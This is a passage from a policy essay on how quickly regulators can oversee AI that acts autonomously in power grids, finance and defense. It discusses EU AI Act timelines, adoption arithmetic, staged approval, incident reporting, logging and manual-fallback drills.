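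The new date lengthens the time from proposal to application from 5.3 to 6.6 years. If a technology with a diffusion time of 12 years was at 10 percent adoption when the Commission made its proposal, it would be at 56 percent when the duties apply, instead of 43. The Commission actually made its proposal much earlier in adoption than that. If only about 1 percent of large utilities let AI act without approval today, the duties will take effect years before most of the uses they are meant for.

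Acting early had the drawback Collingridge predicted. The 2021 proposal came out before ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations.

The act also exempts high-risk systems that were in service before the duties apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's *Recital 177* gives the reason, which is that operators need continuity and time to adapt. The cut-off for the exemption moved along with the duties, as the two versions of the clause in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* show. High-risk systems that companies install in the extra 16 months can therefore stay outside the rules, but those intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

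The exemption matters more for systems that rarely change. Modifying an AI system or putting it to a new use can trigger new duties (CERRE, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, 2026). A bank whose vendor keeps redesigning its model may soon lose the exemption, while a utility that freezes its model to satisfy security rules could keep the exemption for as long as the equipment lasts.

The high-risk category is narrow. Draft examples from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk exclude demand forecasts, assistants that recommend actions, and programs that warn control centers of coming outages. They also exclude forecasts of imbalances between supply and demand, even though, according to the same text, errors in these forecasts could affect grid stability. One example classifies software as high-risk if it detects anomalies and supports decisions about shutdowns or grid stability,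 but another excludes software that detects anomalies for an operator to check. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the strictest duties will not apply to most AI that advises grid operators.

In finance, the high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, with the same December 2027 date, but excludes fraud detection. The act does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military purposes, according to the consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

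The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in critical systems and relies mainly on the existing rules of utility regulators, bank regulators and the Pentagon. For example, NERC's standards apply to grid control rooms whether or not they use AI.

FERC has moved quickly on another effect of AI, the demand from data centers. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on July 16, orders NERC to file reliability standards by December 31. FERC found NERC's own voluntary timelines too slow and uncertain, the National Law Review reports. FERC must still approve the standards, and utilities will need time to comply. The order does not cover AI that helps run the grid.

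### How much time each sector has

The estimates for AI that acts without prior approval can now go into the formula. The table compares two lags, both counted from 10 percent adoption: the roughly four years from the 2003 blackout to binding standards, and the 6.6 years for the EU's AI Act.

| Sector | Diffusion time | Time from 10 to 50% | Adoption after a 4-year lag | Adoption after a 6.6-year lag |
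|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 15–40 years | 7.5–20 years | 15–26% | 19–43% |
| Finance | 9–24 years | 4.5–12 years | 19–44% | 27–74% |
| Defense | 6–24 years | 3–12 years | 19–68% | 27–93% |

Grid regulators could wait for clear evidence of a problem and still have a rule in place before half of large utilities were affected, even if adoption ran at the fast end of the range. Financial regulators could do the same only if they worked as fast as Congress, FERC and NERC did after the 2003 blackout, or if adoption were slower.

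In defense, the time for oversight depends almost entirely on whether there is a large war. At the fastest pace, AI could choose the targets of 10 percent of strikes in 2030 and half of them in 2033, and a binding UN protocol is unlikely before 2031. Defense ministries would have to rely on their own rules just when they were under the most pressure to loosen them.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

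The main obstacle to change is how hard it is to go back, but the model treats 50 percent adoption as the point after which adoption can't be reversed. Regulators could still act at 100 percent if every utility that used AI to operate breakers could switch to manual control within an hour. They would have a problem even at 2 percent if one large utility had lost that ability.

A company's ability to go back to working without AI depends partly on how many of its staff still know how. Suppose 8 percent of a control room's staff leave each year, and their replacements never learn to run the system without AI. After about eight years, half the staff would be unable to do so. This loss of skill begins at each company when it installs the AI, and its pace doesn't depend on how quickly the technology is spreading.

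Existing regulators can also shorten the lag. The ICC was the first federal agency of its kind and took almost twenty years to get effective powers over rates, whereas all three sectors already have supervisors. American regulators introduced trading pauses within five weeks of the Flash Crash, and FERC gave NERC less than six months to write standards for data centers. Even if diffusion took five years, a rule that takes six months would take effect at 15 percent adoption.

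Supervisors can act that quickly only where they already have the power they need. FERC could not make NERC's standards binding until Congress changed the law, and it still has no authority over the local lines where autonomous control is likely to appear first. In defense, the supervisor also buys the systems it oversees.

Governments can still tighten oversight after a technology is widely adopted. Practically every American home depended on the grid by 2003, yet Congress changed how utilities had to run it after that year's blackout. Accidents can make people willing to pay for changes they had resisted for years, but they don't always. The 1965 blackout had led only to voluntary criteria, and the criteria became binding only after the 2003 blackout. One important difference was that a draft law with industry support was ready in 2003. Regulators could prepare for AI in the same way by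 drafting limits on autonomous control now and filling in the numbers later.

Waiting for an accident is a poor plan when the first one could kill many people, or when it would be hard to recognize, such as a credit model unfairly turning down thousands of borrowers one at a time.

Slowing adoption can also do harm. Suppose that 200 utilities wait five years for a tool that would save each of them one serious outage every 50 years. The delay would lead to about 20 outages that the tool would have prevented. But if the tool had a fault that caused one blackout on the scale of 2003 once it was installed everywhere, the delay would probably have been worth it. Regulators seldom know in advance how many outages a tool would prevent or cause, so they have good reason to prefer measures that gain time without stopping adoption. Parson makes a related point that nuclear plants and similar systems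 may have more precautions than they need because nobody understood the risks perfectly.

### Measures that lengthen the window

With staged approval, a regulator allows limited use first and wider use once the evidence is good enough. Twin-engine airliners are the best precedent. American rules long kept them within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines with good reliability records. In 1988 it allowed 180 minutes, normally after a year of experience at 120.

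Approving AI in stages temporarily caps its adoption. If regulators let AI operate breakers at no more than 10 percent of substations until they have reviewed the results, adoption will be at most 10 percent when they decide, however fast utilities want to move. This also delays good systems, but testing in advance can shorten the wait. The FAA approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport when it entered service in 1995, because Boeing had done extra testing beforehand. Utilities could similarly shorten a stage with simulations and trial runs.

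Incident reports let oversight start earlier, because people can learn from small failures before a large one happens. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system through which pilots and controllers can report mistakes, with some protection from penalties.

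Fatal aviation accidents have become much rarer since then, but better aircraft and training also contributed, so nobody knows how much the reports helped. Earlier, the annual railroad reports required by the 1887 act were among its most successful parts, and their national figures on deaths and injuries helped make the case for the Safety Appliance Act. Reports of AI faults would have to reach other companies, because one utility may see a model's rare fault years before another does.

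Investigators also need to find out what a system did, but most utilities may be unable to do this with their AI. After the 2003 blackout, investigators struggled to put events in order because the clocks on many of the grid's recorders were not synchronized, so they recommended synchronized recorders. Regulators took almost five months to reconstruct the half-hour Flash Crash.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short, because ERCOT's older checks could miss some pricing errors for longer than six months, and a company that kept only the minimum would by then have deleted the evidence. Storing logs for several years would cost little compared with a control-room system, but the logs help only if somebody reads them.

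Organizations can return to manual operation more easily if their staff practice it. On December 23, 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the companies had manual controls and staff who knew how to use them. A utility that had removed those controls, or let its crews forget how to use them, would have taken much longer to restore power.

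Drills have to cover judgment as well as technique. NASA researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and reported in 2014 that the pilots could still fly well by hand, even those who seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer's map and noticing failed instruments. The control-room equivalent would be an operator who can still open a breaker but no longer knows which one to open.

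Manual operation can't replace AI where people are too slow, as in protecting a power line or stopping a missile. The fallback in those cases has to be an older automatic system. A utility could keep its fixed-rule relays connected and test them regularly, so that engineers could switch off the learned model in an afternoon. A trading firm can also stop trading, but a ship under missile attack has to keep defending itself, so its crew needs to know before the battle whether the older system still works.
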